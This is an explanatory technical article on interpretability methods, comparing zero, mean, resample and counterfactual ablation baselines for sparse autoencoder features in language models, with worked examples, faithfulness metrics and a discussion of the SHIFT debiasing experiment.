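# Ablation baselines for sparse dictionary features: zero, mean and counterfactual values

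## What is a sparse dictionary feature, and what does it mean to ablate one?

Ablation is an experiment in which a researcher overwrites part of a neural network's internal state while the network processes an input, lets the rest of the computation run, and measures how the output changes. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a trained network through its internal parts, use ablation to find out whether a given part matters for a given behaviour. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024) describes the aim as "deleting" a causal pathway, but the rest of the computation still needs a number in place of the old one. This replacement is the ablation baseline. Common choices are zero, the part's average value, and the value the part takes on a different input.

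Since about 2023, researchers have often ablated features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a second network trained to express the internal state of the network being studied as a sum of a few directions from a very large set, called the dictionary.

### The vectors inside a language model

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a vector for each token through a stack of layers. This vector is called the residual stream. In each layer, attention heads add information from the vectors of earlier tokens, and then an MLP block (a small two-step network) processes each token's vector separately through a wide row of simple units called neurons and adds the result. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the stream as a running sum, in which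 the value after a layer equals the value before it plus the attention and MLP outputs. Because layers only add to the stream, a head in an early layer can directly influence any later component. The vector after the final layer determines the probabilities of the next token.

An "activation vector" can mean the residual stream at one token after some layer, or what an attention or MLP block adds to the residual stream at that token. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, a residual stream vector has 2,304 entries. The model has 26 layers, with 208 attention heads and 239,616 MLP neurons in total.

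In subject-verb agreement, for example, a competent model should give "is" a higher probability than "are" after "The teacher", and a lower one after "The teachers". *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) studies pairs of prompts like these, which differ only in the subject's grammatical number. For the prompt "The teacher", let the metric m be log P("is") − log P("are"), so that m is positive when the model gives the correct verb the higher probability. (The paper subtracts in the opposite order for this pair, which flips the sign of every effect and changes nothing else.) The research question is which internal parts of the model carry the subject's number to the place where it predicts the verb.

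### The dictionary and its error term

Neurons look like the natural parts to test, but on the usual view a single neuron responds to a jumble of unrelated things. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, explain this by superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than its vectors have dimensions by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. An SAE is an attempt to recover those directions. (The case against neurons is weaker than it once looked: Arora and colleagues find neuron circuits about as small as SAE circuits, provided one takes the neurons inside the MLP block and not the block's output.)

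Given an activation vector x, the SAE produces the decomposition

x = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) vᵢ + b + ε(x)

Here vᵢ is the i-th direction in the dictionary, a unit vector with as many entries as x. The number fᵢ(x) is the feature activation, which measures how strongly feature i is present at this token. The vector b is the same for every input. The last term, ε(x), is the SAE error term, the part of x that the other terms don't reproduce.

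The first half of the SAE, the encoder, computes fᵢ(x) by taking a weighted sum of the entries of x, adding a constant and, in the basic design, replacing any negative result with zero. The second half, the decoder, multiplies each activation by its direction and adds everything up. Training penalises both the squared size of the error and the total size of the activations, and the second penalty drives most activations to exactly zero. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic production model from early 2024. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token.

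The error term can account for a large share of the variance of the activations. Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries explain at least 65% of that variance, which leaves up to 35% unexplained. Marks and colleagues put the error at 1–15% of the variance in Pythia-70M, a very small model. For Gemma 2 2B, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) reports an unexplained fraction of 0.06 at the first layer and 0.53 at layer 22, measured on the prompts of the paper's own tasks.

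So replacing x with its reconstruction would damage the model before the experiment began. When Marks and colleagues removed the residual-stream error terms from their circuits, performance collapsed, though removing the error terms of attention and MLP blocks did less harm. The standard procedure therefore keeps the error. The researcher runs the model on the prompt up to the chosen layer, encodes x to get the feature activations, and subtracts the reconstruction from x to get ε(x). The researcher then writes the sum of the reconstruction and ε(x) back into the forward pass. This sum equals x exactly, so the model's output does not change until the researcher edits a feature.

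The error ε must stay fixed during the edit. If the code recomputed it afterwards as x minus the new reconstruction, the reconstruction and error would again sum to x, and every ablation would appear to do nothing. Marks and colleagues note that the gradient of the metric with respect to every feature is likewise zero unless the software treats ε as a constant.

However, when the error is held fixed, ablating features leaves any information in the error intact. A team at AI Safety Camp, a volunteer research programme, reports in *What is the functional role of SAE errors?* that copying only the error terms from one agreement prompt to its partner pushes the model towards the partner's verb. The error evidently contains some information about the subject's number. Ablating features therefore removes only what the dictionary has captured of a concept, which may be less than what the model uses.

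### Replacing one activation

Let rᵢ be the replacement value for feature i. Write out the decomposition before and after the replacement, subtract, and every term but one cancels:

x_new − x = (rᵢ − fᵢ(x)) vᵢ

The edit moves the activation vector along a fixed direction by the difference between the new value and the old. Edits to several features add together. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) give this formula in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, with a separate replacement value for each token position. When rᵢ = 0, the edit subtracts fᵢvᵢ, and *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) defines feature ablation as this subtraction from the residual stream.

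The baselines differ only in rᵢ. Zero ablation sets rᵢ = 0. Mean ablation sets rᵢ to the feature's average activation over a reference set of inputs. That set needs to be stated, since *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, a post about the 2024 paper, calls mean ablation "underspecified" without a dataset. Counterfactual patching sets rᵢ to the same feature's activation on a paired input, here "The teachers".

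The AI Safety Camp post uses a made-up feature whose activation is 1 on "The teacher" and 2 on "The teachers". If those two prompts are also the reference set, the mean is 1.5, and the three edits to the run on "The teacher" are as follows.

| Baseline | rᵢ | Edit to x |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −1 × vᵢ |
| Mean | 1.5 | +0.5 × vᵢ |
| Counterfactual value | 2 | +1 × vᵢ |

The edits differ even in sign. If increasing this feature pushes the model towards "are", the mean and the counterfactual value both lower m, while zero ablation raises it. Real features are inactive at most tokens, where fᵢ is 0 and the whole edit comes from rᵢ.

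Papers use these names inconsistently. Resample ablation usually means taking rᵢ from an input drawn at random from the reference set, but Li and Subramani use the term for a value from the paired input. In their interpretability benchmark *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) call the paired version "activation patching" and note that others also use that term for zeroing and adding noise. A paper's methods section is therefore a safer guide to rᵢ than the label. Papers also differ in how they handle token positions. Guo and colleagues zero a feature at every token but the first, whereas Marks and colleagues, when their prompts follow a template, treat the same feature at two positions as two separate parts.

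The effect of the edit is the metric after it minus the metric before. Measuring this exactly takes one run of the model per feature, which is too slow when there are hundreds of thousands of features (Li and Subramani's dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B contain 425,984). Researchers therefore often start with an estimate called attribution patching, which multiplies the size of the edit by the slope of the metric:

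estimated effect = (rᵢ − fᵢ) × ∂m/∂fᵢ

One backward pass through the model gives the slopes for all features at once. Marks and colleagues found the estimate accurate except in the earliest layers, where it is too small, and they switched to a version that takes more compute and averages the slope over ten points between the old value and the new. Both versions depend on the baseline. When Li and Subramani scored features by comparing paired prompts, only about 10,700 to 31,100 features per example got a nonzero score, because all the others had the same activation on both prompts. The choice of rᵢ can therefore exclude a feature from the candidates before anyone ablates it.

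### Ablating everything else

Researchers usually want to find a circuit, a subset of the model's parts that produces the behaviour, rather than just a list of important features. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced the standard way to test one. They identified 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small that supply the missing final name in sentences such as "Mary and John went to a shop, and John handed a drink to", where the correct answer is "Mary". They then ablated the other heads to see what those 26 could do by themselves. In Marks and colleagues' version, the parts are features and error terms at particular token positions. If M is the full model and C is the circuit, everything outside the circuit is its complement, M∖C.

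This is very different from ablating a single feature, although both are called ablation. When a researcher ablates one feature on "The teacher", the rest of the activation vector is unchanged, and the experiment tests whether the model needs that feature. Testing a circuit of 100 features in Li and Subramani's setting would mean overwriting more than 425,000 others, across all 26 layers, to see whether the 100 are enough on their own. A baseline that distorts each activation only slightly might do no visible harm in the first experiment but a great deal in the second.

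The usual score for a circuit is faithfulness. Let m(C) be the average of the metric over a dataset when the researcher ablates everything outside C, and let m(∅) be the average for the empty circuit, the model with every part under study ablated. In the form that Marks and colleagues introduced, and that Arora and colleagues and Mueller and colleagues still use,

faithfulness(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

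A score of 1 means the circuit does as well on the metric as the full model, and 0 means it does no better than the empty circuit. The score can also be below 0 or above 1.

The baseline enters this formula twice. It affects m(C) because it determines what the surviving parts receive from all the others. Niels and Iván give a simple case in *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*. If a group of parts outside the circuit outputs the same nonzero value on every prompt of the task, zeroing the group is likely to ruin the score, while resampling it will not change the score.

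The baseline also sets m(∅), the value of m at which faithfulness is zero. Under mean ablation, the empty circuit has no information about the particular prompt, so it should not strongly favour either verb. The AI Safety Camp team found values of m(∅) between −1 and 1 on agreement prompts. Under counterfactual patching, if both the features and the error terms take their values from "The teachers", the model's state is the same as its state on "The teachers", and m(∅) is strongly negative. In an invented example, m(M) = 4, and m(∅) is 0 under mean ablation but −4 under counterfactual patching. A circuit with m(C) = 2 then has a faithfulness of 2/4 = 0.5 under mean ablation and 6/8 = 0.75 under counterfactual patching, though it favours the right verb by the same margin in both cases.

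Faithfulness scores can be misleading when the denominator, m(M) − m(∅), is small. Marks and colleagues average the metric over the dataset before dividing. The AI Safety Camp team divided for each prompt and then averaged, and got scores far outside the range from 0 to 1 on prompts where the full model was unsure of the verb, because m(M) and m(∅) are nearly equal on those prompts. When the team kept only prompts with m(M) above 4 (16,433 out of 50,538), the mean faithfulness of a circuit of about a thousand parts fell from 0.833 to 0.526. The circuit worked well on about half of the remaining prompts and failed almost completely on the other half, which can't be seen from either average.

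A circuit can also score well on faithfulness while leaving out relevant features. Suppose two features each encode the subject's number, and either one is enough to get the verb right. A circuit that contains only one of them can score 1. Completeness is meant to detect this omission. The researcher ablates the circuit, keeps the complement, and computes the same ratio with m(M∖C) in place of m(C). The ideal value is 0, since the complement of a complete circuit can't do the task. In the two-feature case, the complement still contains the other feature and scores close to 1.

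Wang and colleagues' original definition of completeness is stricter than the complement score. It requires the circuit and the full model to perform alike after the removal of any subset K of the circuit, while the complement score covers only the case where K is the whole circuit. They had found redundancy in GPT-2 small, where backup heads start to copy the name when the regular heads are removed. Niels and Iván think it is debatable whether a circuit should include such backups at all.

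## Why do baselines act differently on features than on neurons or attention heads?

Ablation changes an activation by the replacement value minus the original value, so the size of the change depends on the values the component normally takes. These values differ greatly between attention heads, neurons and SAE features.

### What the activations look like

At each token, an attention head computes a weighted average of information from the tokens so far. The weights sum to 1, so they can't all be zero, and the head adds some vector to the residual stream on practically every input. Nearly all entries of that vector are nonzero. The head's output is h(x) = h̄ + d(x), where h̄ is its average output over the reference set and d(x) is the deviation from that average on input x. Mean ablation removes d(x) and keeps h̄, while zero ablation removes both.

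Because layers only add to the residual stream, zeroing a head or an MLP block is the same as deleting it from the network. Mean-ablating it is the same as deleting it and adding a fixed vector, its mean output h̄, in its place. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) use both equivalences in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* to cut a model down to the parts that a single task needs, with up to 82.77% fewer parameters. However, the later layers learned their weights with h̄ always present, so zeroing can do damage in Niels and Iván's case, where the parts have the same output on every prompt.

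Neurons are harder to classify because papers use the word for two different things. Arora and colleagues distinguish MLP activations, the values in an MLP block's wide hidden layer, from the MLP output, the vector the block adds to the residual stream. Each entry of the output is a weighted sum of thousands of activations, so it can have either sign and is almost never zero. Circuits built from MLP outputs need about 100 times as many parts as circuits built from MLP activations. Arora and colleagues attribute this to the nonlinear function that the block applies to each activation separately, which gives individual activations a special status that output entries lack.

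In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, an MLP activation is the product SiLU(g) × u, where g and u are two different weighted sums of the block's input. SiLU(g) is close to g when g is large and positive, and close to zero when g is strongly negative. An activation is therefore often near zero but hardly ever exactly zero, and it can be negative because u can be. A neuron's positive and negative activations can also correspond to different things in the text. For example, one neuron in layer 30 has its largest positive values on the English pronoun "it" and its most negative values on various Russian nouns and pronouns. Zero lies in the middle of this neuron's range, between the two kinds of response.

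A feature activation, by contrast, can't go below zero, and zero is by far its most common value. A dictionary's average firing rate is the number of features active per token divided by the total number of features. For Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary, this is below 0.001%. *Llama Scope* (2024), a set of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, keeps 50 features active per token, which gives an average firing rate of 0.15% in its dictionaries of 32,768 features. Wider dictionaries spread the same 50 over more features, and their measured firing rates are lower.

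Setting a feature to zero gives it the value it already has on most tokens, while setting an attention head's output to zero gives it a value it almost never has. The SAE also stores some of what is constant across inputs in a separate vector, b, which ablating features does not change.

### A feature that fires on 1% of tokens

Suppose a feature has an activation of 10 on 1% of tokens and 0 on the rest, so its mean over all tokens is 0.1. The table shows how much each of three baselines changes the activation, with resampled values drawn at random from the same tokens.

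| Baseline | Firing token | Silent token | Average squared edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | −10 | 0 | 1 |
| Mean | −9.9 | +0.1 | 0.99 |
| Resample | −10 (99% of draws) or 0 | +10 (1% of draws) or 0 | 1.98 |

To derive the last column, let p be the firing rate and a the activation when the feature fires. The feature's direction v has length 1, so the squared length of the edit equals the squared change in the activation.

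- Under zero ablation, the change is −a with probability p and 0 otherwise. The average square is p a² = 0.01 × 100 = 1.
- Under mean ablation, the replacement is pa. Firing tokens change by −(1 − p)a and silent tokens by +pa. The average square is p(1 − p)²a² + (1 − p)p²a², which simplifies to p(1 − p)a² = 0.99.
- Under resampling, the activation changes only if exactly one of the two tokens, the original and the one drawn, is a firing token. This has probability 2p(1 − p), and the change then has size a, so the average square is 2p(1 − p)a² = 1.98.

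These are special cases of a rule that holds for any distribution of activations. The average squared edit is the variance plus the squared mean under zero ablation, the variance alone under mean ablation, and twice the variance under resampling. For a head, these quantities are summed over the entries of its output. In the example, the variance is 0.99 and the squared mean is 0.01, so zero and mean ablation make edits of nearly the same size. When a head's average output h̄ is large compared with its deviations from h̄, most of the zero-ablation edit is h̄.

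The difference between the two edits is also the same at every token. Writing μ for the mean and f for the feature's original activation, the zero edit minus the mean edit is

(0 − f)v − (μ − f)v = −μv

The activation vectors in the two ablated runs therefore differ by exactly 0.1v, whether or not the feature was active. On a firing token, this difference is 1% of the edit. Resampling also matches zero ablation on most firing tokens, since 99 out of 100 draws return 0. But half of its average squared edit comes from silent tokens, where one draw in 100 switches the feature on at full strength.

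Measuring edits by their squared size can make zero and mean ablation look more alike than they are, because squaring gives little weight to small edits, even when they occur at many tokens. The average absolute change is 0.1 under zero ablation and 0.198 under mean ablation. Half of the mean-ablation change comes from small upward shifts on tokens where the feature is inactive.

Those shifts can alter the average effect on the output. Let g be the slope of the metric along v, which says how much the metric rises per unit increase in the feature. Guo and colleagues show that, to a first approximation, the average effect of zero ablation is the sum of two terms:

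average effect of zeroing ≈ −E[f] E[g] − cov(f, g)

Here E is an average over inputs and cov is the covariance, which is positive when the slope tends to be higher where the feature is more active. Under mean ablation the average edit is zero, so only −cov(f, g) remains. Guo and colleagues note that the covariance term can be larger than the first term when a feature fires rarely, because its activations then vary a lot relative to their mean. In the example, the standard deviation of the activations is about ten times their mean.

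With the example's numbers, the average effect is −0.1 g_on for zero ablation and −0.099 (g_on − g_off) for mean ablation, where g_on and g_off are the average slopes on firing and silent tokens. If the metric responds to the feature's direction only where the feature fires, g_off is 0 and the two results agree to within 1%. If the metric is equally sensitive everywhere, mean ablation has no average effect at all, because the many small increases cancel the few large decreases. Averaging only over firing tokens avoids this cancellation. (Mean-ablating thousands of features at once causes a separate problem, because the small shifts add up within a single activation vector.)

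### Features that fire on every prompt of a task

The firing rate p depends on the dataset as well as the feature. In the subject-verb example, one feature might mark plural nouns and another might be active whenever a verb is likely to come next. Both might fire on a small percentage of tokens in ordinary text, but at the subject position in the task's prompts, the plural feature fires on half the prompts and the verb feature on all of them. If each feature has an activation of 10 whenever it fires, and the reference set consists of the task's prompts, the formulas give the following results.

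| Firing rate in the reference set | Mean | Squared edit, zero | Squared edit, mean | Squared edit, resample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 | 1 | 0.99 | 1.98 |
| 50% | 5 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, mean ablation and resampling do nothing, while zero ablation removes the whole activation. This barely changes if the activation varies a little. If the verb feature is 9 on half the prompts and 11 on the other half, the average squared edit is 101 for zero ablation, 1 for mean ablation and 2 for resampling. Such a feature behaves much like an attention head with a large average output. A researcher who zeroes it may find that the model can no longer do the task, while one who mean-ablates it may find no effect. These results are compatible, because the model may need the feature to predict a verb at all, even though the feature has nothing to do with whether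 the verb is "is" or "are".

In the 50% row, mean ablation creates a different problem by turning on the plural feature at half strength on singular prompts, where it should be inactive.

Some features are constant over a task because its prompts start with the same token, as "The teacher" and "The teachers" do. A language model computes the vectors at each position only from the token there and the ones before it, so every feature has the same activation at "The" in any prompt that starts with it. If the researcher takes a separate mean for each position, mean ablation changes nothing at "The". Resampling from the same position and copying the value from the paired prompt also change nothing, but zero ablation still removes every active feature there. The same is true of heads and neurons at that position.

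All of this assumes that the researcher takes the mean over the task's prompts. If they take it over ordinary text instead, the verb feature's mean might be only 0.1, and mean ablation would remove nearly all of its activation, with almost the same effect as zero ablation. The choice between zero and an ordinary-text mean also hardly matters for a rare feature on a token where it fires. When a feature is active throughout the task, the choice of reference set can matter more than the choice between zero and mean.

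### How often real features fire

The two-valued feature is an idealisation, but measured firing rates support the basic picture. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on Gemma 2 9B and recorded activations over 10,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens. Fewer than 0.06% of the features, or about 80 per dictionary, fired on more than 10% of tokens. *Llama Scope* reports that about 10% of features in a satisfactory SAE don't fire once in 100,000 tokens. On such a sample, all three baselines leave these features unchanged.

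The exceptions are few, but they account for a lot of the activity. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured firing rates in more than 600 SAEs. Typically, only 0.02–0.04% of features fire on more than 90% of inputs, though in one extreme case 10.18% do. But the ten most frequent features supply 7.8% of the total activation on an input in the median SAE, and over 30% in some. A tiny share of the dictionary can be a large share of the features active at a given token. For example, 50 features that each fire on 20% of tokens would make up 0.04% of a dictionary of 131,000, but on average ten of them would be active at once.

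Researchers call a feature dense if it fires on more than about 10% of tokens. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes the densest ones in SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 small. One of them, active on about 40% of tokens, grows stronger towards the end of the context, and another, active on about 35%, grows stronger towards the beginning. A third is much larger at the first token than elsewhere. If a task's prompts all have the same length, features that track position are likely to be nearly constant across prompts at each position. Mean ablation with a separate mean for each position would then barely change them, while zero ablation would remove positional information that the model may need for any task.

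Researchers have disagreed about whether dense features are real. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that they tend to be harder to interpret, and Zhang and Wang found the same of the features that contribute most to the total activation. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that dense features reflect something in the model. Sun and colleagues took an SAE for the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, removed everything along the directions of its dense features from the model's activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned almost no dense features. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of sparser features, the new SAE did learn dense features. They identified some dense features that track position, parts of speech or the first letter of the next token, but they explained fewer than half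 of the dense features and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse ones. The disagreement may not matter much for ablation, because even a noisy mixture carries information that the model could be using.

Dense features also tend to come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* conjectures that this is a failure of training, where one feature cancels spurious activations of the other. Sun and colleagues interpret each pair as representing a single signed quantity, with one feature for positive values and the other for negative ones, because SAE activations can't be negative. They found a nearly opposite partner for most features that fire on more than 30% of tokens, which seems too regular for a failure of training.

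If they are right, ablating only one member of a pair has strange effects. Suppose the signed quantity is +4 on half of all tokens and −4 on the rest. Each feature is then 4 half the time and 0 otherwise, with a mean of 2. Zeroing the positive feature changes +4 to 0 and leaves −4 unchanged. Mean-ablating it changes +4 to +2 and −4 to −2, which halves the quantity everywhere. Ablating both features with either baseline sets the quantity to 0 at every token, because the two means cancel. In general, zero and mean ablation of a pair differ by the difference between the two means. A pair treated as one unit therefore resembles a neuron that takes both signs more than an ordinary feature.

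Sun and colleagues avoided this problem in their own ablations. To test whether certain dense features control how uncertain the model is about the next token, they replaced the residual stream's whole component along a feature's direction with a constant taken from the SAE's decoder bias. This ablates both features in a pair at once. It also removes whatever the error term contains along that direction, which feature ablation leaves in place.

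### Values that the encoder never outputs

Many SAEs since 2024 use a different cut-off from the basic design, which outputs the encoder's weighted sum, z, whenever it is positive. The JumpReLU encoder, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced to SAEs, uses a positive threshold θ instead:

f = z if z > θ, and f = 0 otherwise

Each feature has its own threshold, learned in training. The threshold is useful because z is often small but still positive when the concept is absent. The basic encoder would output that small value, as if the concept were faintly present, whereas JumpReLU sets values below the threshold to zero and leaves larger ones unchanged. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a widely used set of SAEs for Gemma 2, uses JumpReLU, as do the new SAEs for the Qwen3 models in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

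A JumpReLU feature is thus either 0 or above θ, but its mean can easily fall between the two. The mean equals the firing rate times the average activation on firing tokens, so it is below θ whenever the firing rate is below θ divided by that average. If θ is 1 and the average is 10, this holds for every feature that fires on less than 10% of tokens, as nearly all do. Mean ablation then sets the feature to a value that its encoder can't output. Resampling and counterfactual patching can't do this, because they copy values that the encoder output on another input.

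It is less clear that this does any harm. The SAE isn't part of the model, and the later layers receive only the edited activation vector. As Guo and colleagues point out, the threshold affects the size of the edit but not the slope of the model's output. Small amounts of v also occur in the model's normal activations. When the encoder discards a value of z below the threshold, the corresponding part of the activation vector remains in the error term. When Sun and colleagues looked for features that track position, they measured the component of the residual stream along each feature's direction instead of the feature activation, because they suspected that the direction holds positional information even where the feature is inactive.

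In some cases the mean may be a more realistic value than zero. Suppose for simplicity that z is the component of the activation vector along v, that θ is 1, and that z is typically 0.5 when the concept is absent. On a silent token the feature's value is 0, but the model still receives a component of 0.5. On a firing token with z = 10, zero ablation subtracts 10 and leaves a component of 0, which is below the typical 0.5. A replacement value of 0.1 leaves a component of 0.1, which is slightly closer to 0.5, even though the encoder could never output 0.1.

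## What does setting a feature to zero measure?

Zeroing a feature at a token shows only what the model would have done if that feature had not fired there. The prompt, the outputs of earlier layers and the rest of the activation vector stay the same.

Setting a feature to zero is not equivalent to giving the model a text that lacks the concept. Suppose one feature fires on plural subjects and another on singular ones. Zeroing the plural feature on "The teachers" does not make the subject singular, because the singular feature stays inactive.

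### Inputs without a partner

Zero ablation needs only the original input, so it can be used when there is no partner input to copy values from. A partner for "The teacher" is easy to write, but it is unclear what the partner of a paragraph from a web page would be. Marks and colleagues copy values from the partner when they have pairs and use zero when they have single inputs. They used zero to build circuits for thousands of clusters of text snippets, which an algorithm had grouped by Pythia-70M's activations and gradients. The metric was the negative log probability of the actual next token. They summed each feature's effects over token positions before averaging over snippets, because the snippets share no template.

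With rᵢ = 0, the attribution estimate becomes −fᵢ × ∂m/∂fᵢ. Both this estimate and the exact effect are zero whenever the feature is silent, so only the features that fire on an input can get a score. This makes the search cheap, but it also hides something. On "The teacher", the silence of the plural feature may be part of the reason why the model prefers "is", and zeroing the feature can't reveal this. (Copying its value from "The teachers" can.)

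### Removing gender from a classifier

The best-known practical use of zeroing is SHIFT, a method by Marks and colleagues for removing an unwanted signal from a classifier. They trained a linear classifier on top of Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses, using professional biographies labeled with profession and gender. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the label perfectly. On a set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses, the classifier's answers matched gender far more often than profession.

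Marks and colleagues then used the zero-ablation estimate to find a circuit of 67 features behind the classifier's accuracy on its training set. They inspected the texts that activate each feature most strongly and the tokens whose probabilities depend on it most. They judged 55 features irrelevant to profession, including some that promote female-associated words in biographies of women, and ablated all 55. This step used no labels from the balanced set.

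| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT: 55 features picked by inspection | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then more training on the biased set | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Zeroing 55 features picked with balanced labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Mean-ablating 55 neurons picked with balanced labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
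| Trained on balanced labels from the start | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Chance is 50% in the first two columns, and the last column shows the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups. SHIFT removed almost all of the classifier's reliance on gender. Zero is a natural baseline here because the aim is to delete a signal and a biography has no obvious counterfactual partner.

The comparison with neurons is less clean because it used a different baseline, mean ablation. I doubt this helped the features. Zero and the mean are both constants, so either one removes everything a unit conveys about the individual biography. The two differ by a fixed shift of the activation vector, which can still lower accuracy by pushing most biographies to the same side of the classifier's threshold. The neurons in this experiment are single entries of the model's vectors, which can have large averages, so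 zeroing them could have caused a large shift that mean ablation avoids. For the features, the choice between zero and the mean matters mainly for those that fire throughout most biographies.

Using 55 units for both is a bigger problem. In Marks and colleagues' agreement tasks, fewer than 100 features explained most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half. Fifty-five neurons may therefore cover only a small part of what the model encodes about gender. However, using balanced labels to pick the neurons gave them an advantage that SHIFT didn't have. The experiment is good evidence that 55 features can remove more of the gender signal than 55 neurons, but a larger set of neurons might have done as well. Marks and colleagues could also hardly interpret any of the neurons, so they could not pick them by inspection.

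### What the average effect consists of

SHIFT applies the same rule to every biography, but zeroing changes the metric by a different amount for each one, roughly −f × g, where g is again the slope of the metric along the feature's direction. The average effect is the sum of the two terms that Guo and colleagues derive: the mean term −E[f] E[g] and the covariance term −cov(f, g). If the feature fires at several positions, each position contributes its own pair of terms.

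A researcher could predict the mean term by separately measuring the feature's average activation and the average response to steering, which means adding the same small amount of the feature's direction on every prompt. Unlike these averages, the covariance term captures any tendency of the model to be more sensitive to the direction on prompts where the feature fires.

For a feature at one position, the relative size of the terms is

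|covariance term| / |mean term| = |corr(f, g)| × CV(f) × CV(g)

where CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation divided by the absolute value of the mean. With the CV(f) of about 10 from the example of a feature that fires on 1% of tokens, and a CV(g) of 1, a correlation of just 0.1 makes the two terms about equal.

Guo and colleagues also give a toy case in which f is 0 on half the prompts and 2 on the other half, and the metric is f²/4. The slope is f/2, which is 0 or 1 on these prompts. Both terms of the estimate are −0.5, so the estimated average effect is −1. The exact average effect is −0.5, because zeroing f lowers the metric from 1 to 0 on half the prompts and changes nothing on the rest. The estimate overstates the effect because it uses the slope at f = 2, and the slope flattens as f falls to 0.

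Guo and colleagues tested this in four models, with one SAE each, on tasks such as naming a country's capital or subtracting two-digit numbers. They studied features that a statistical screen had associated with the probability of the right answer. The last column of the table covers single-feature ablations with a nonzero effect, and gives the share in which −f × g, computed for the individual prompt and summed over positions, had the right sign.

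| Model | Feature–task pairs | Covariance term is larger | Covariance term reverses the sign | Correct sign for single ablations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46 | 52% | 26% | 92% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 230 | 34% | 17% | 91% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 457 | 39% | 18% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23 | 17% | 4% | 97% |

The covariance shares depend heavily on how the features are chosen. When Guo and colleagues instead chose features that fire at the final position on at least 10% of prompts and have the largest regression coefficients, the covariance term was larger for only 3–4% of them on the Gemma models. This fits the formula because frequent firing lowers CV(f). Many of the individual covariances are also uncertain. On Gemma 2 9B, only 58 of 447 differed significantly from zero.

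The sign agreement is stronger evidence because it compares predictions with actual ablations. Guo and colleagues contrast it with a linear probe, a regression of the output on the feature's activation at the last token, which got the sign right in only 17–35% of cases. The probe's rate can fall below 50% because it predicts no change whenever the feature is inactive at the last token, which they count as a miss. Predicting the size of the effect is harder than predicting its sign. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was above 0.94 on GPT-2 and Llama but only about 0.6 on the Gemma models.

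Guo and colleagues chose one example as an illustration after seeing the overall results. In it, Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Zeroing the feature that the screen ranked first raises this to 0.353. Zeroing the 23rd-ranked feature raises it to 0.403, although this edit is only a quarter as large. Neither a strong association with the answer nor a large activation guarantees that zeroing a feature will have a large effect.

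### Features for single words

Guo and colleagues tested one layer per model. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) zeroed features at nearly every layer of five models and at one layer of GPT-2 small. They chose features that correspond to a single word, such as "Manhattan", because the expected result is clear. Without the feature, the model should give that word a lower logit (the score it converts into a probability). For comparison, they also zeroed other features with similar activation strengths.

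The word's logit fell significantly more than in the comparison group in 178 of 208 tests, each covering one layer of one set of SAEs. Most of the exceptions come from Gemma 3 1B, where the Gemma Scope SAEs gave a significant result in only 9 of 26 layers. But many of the effects are tiny. For Gemma Scope on Gemma 2 2B, the median change was −0.0024, which lowers the odds of the word by about a quarter of one percent. Cho and colleagues measure the logit at the position where the feature fires, where the model is already predicting the next token. The test therefore seems to measure how much the feature makes the model repeat the word, which is only one way a model might use it.

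In the Gemma models, the direct effect grows with depth. For Gemma Scope on Gemma 2 2B, the average drop was 0.020 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.262 in the last quarter. Early ablations caused 4 to 16 times as much total disruption in later layers as late ablations did, but early layers also have more layers after them to disrupt. In Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, the largest average drop, 1.83, came at layer 1, and the drops near the end were mostly smaller than those in the middle.

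The three SAE families in the study also gave different results. Cho and colleagues read each word's rank directly from the activation vector at the edited layer, before and after zeroing. With Llama Scope, the rank stayed within about twice its original value for 96–98% of features, compared with 62–71% for Gemma Scope on the two Gemma 2 models. They conclude that Llama Scope's features are "locally redundant", meaning that other features compensate when one is zeroed.

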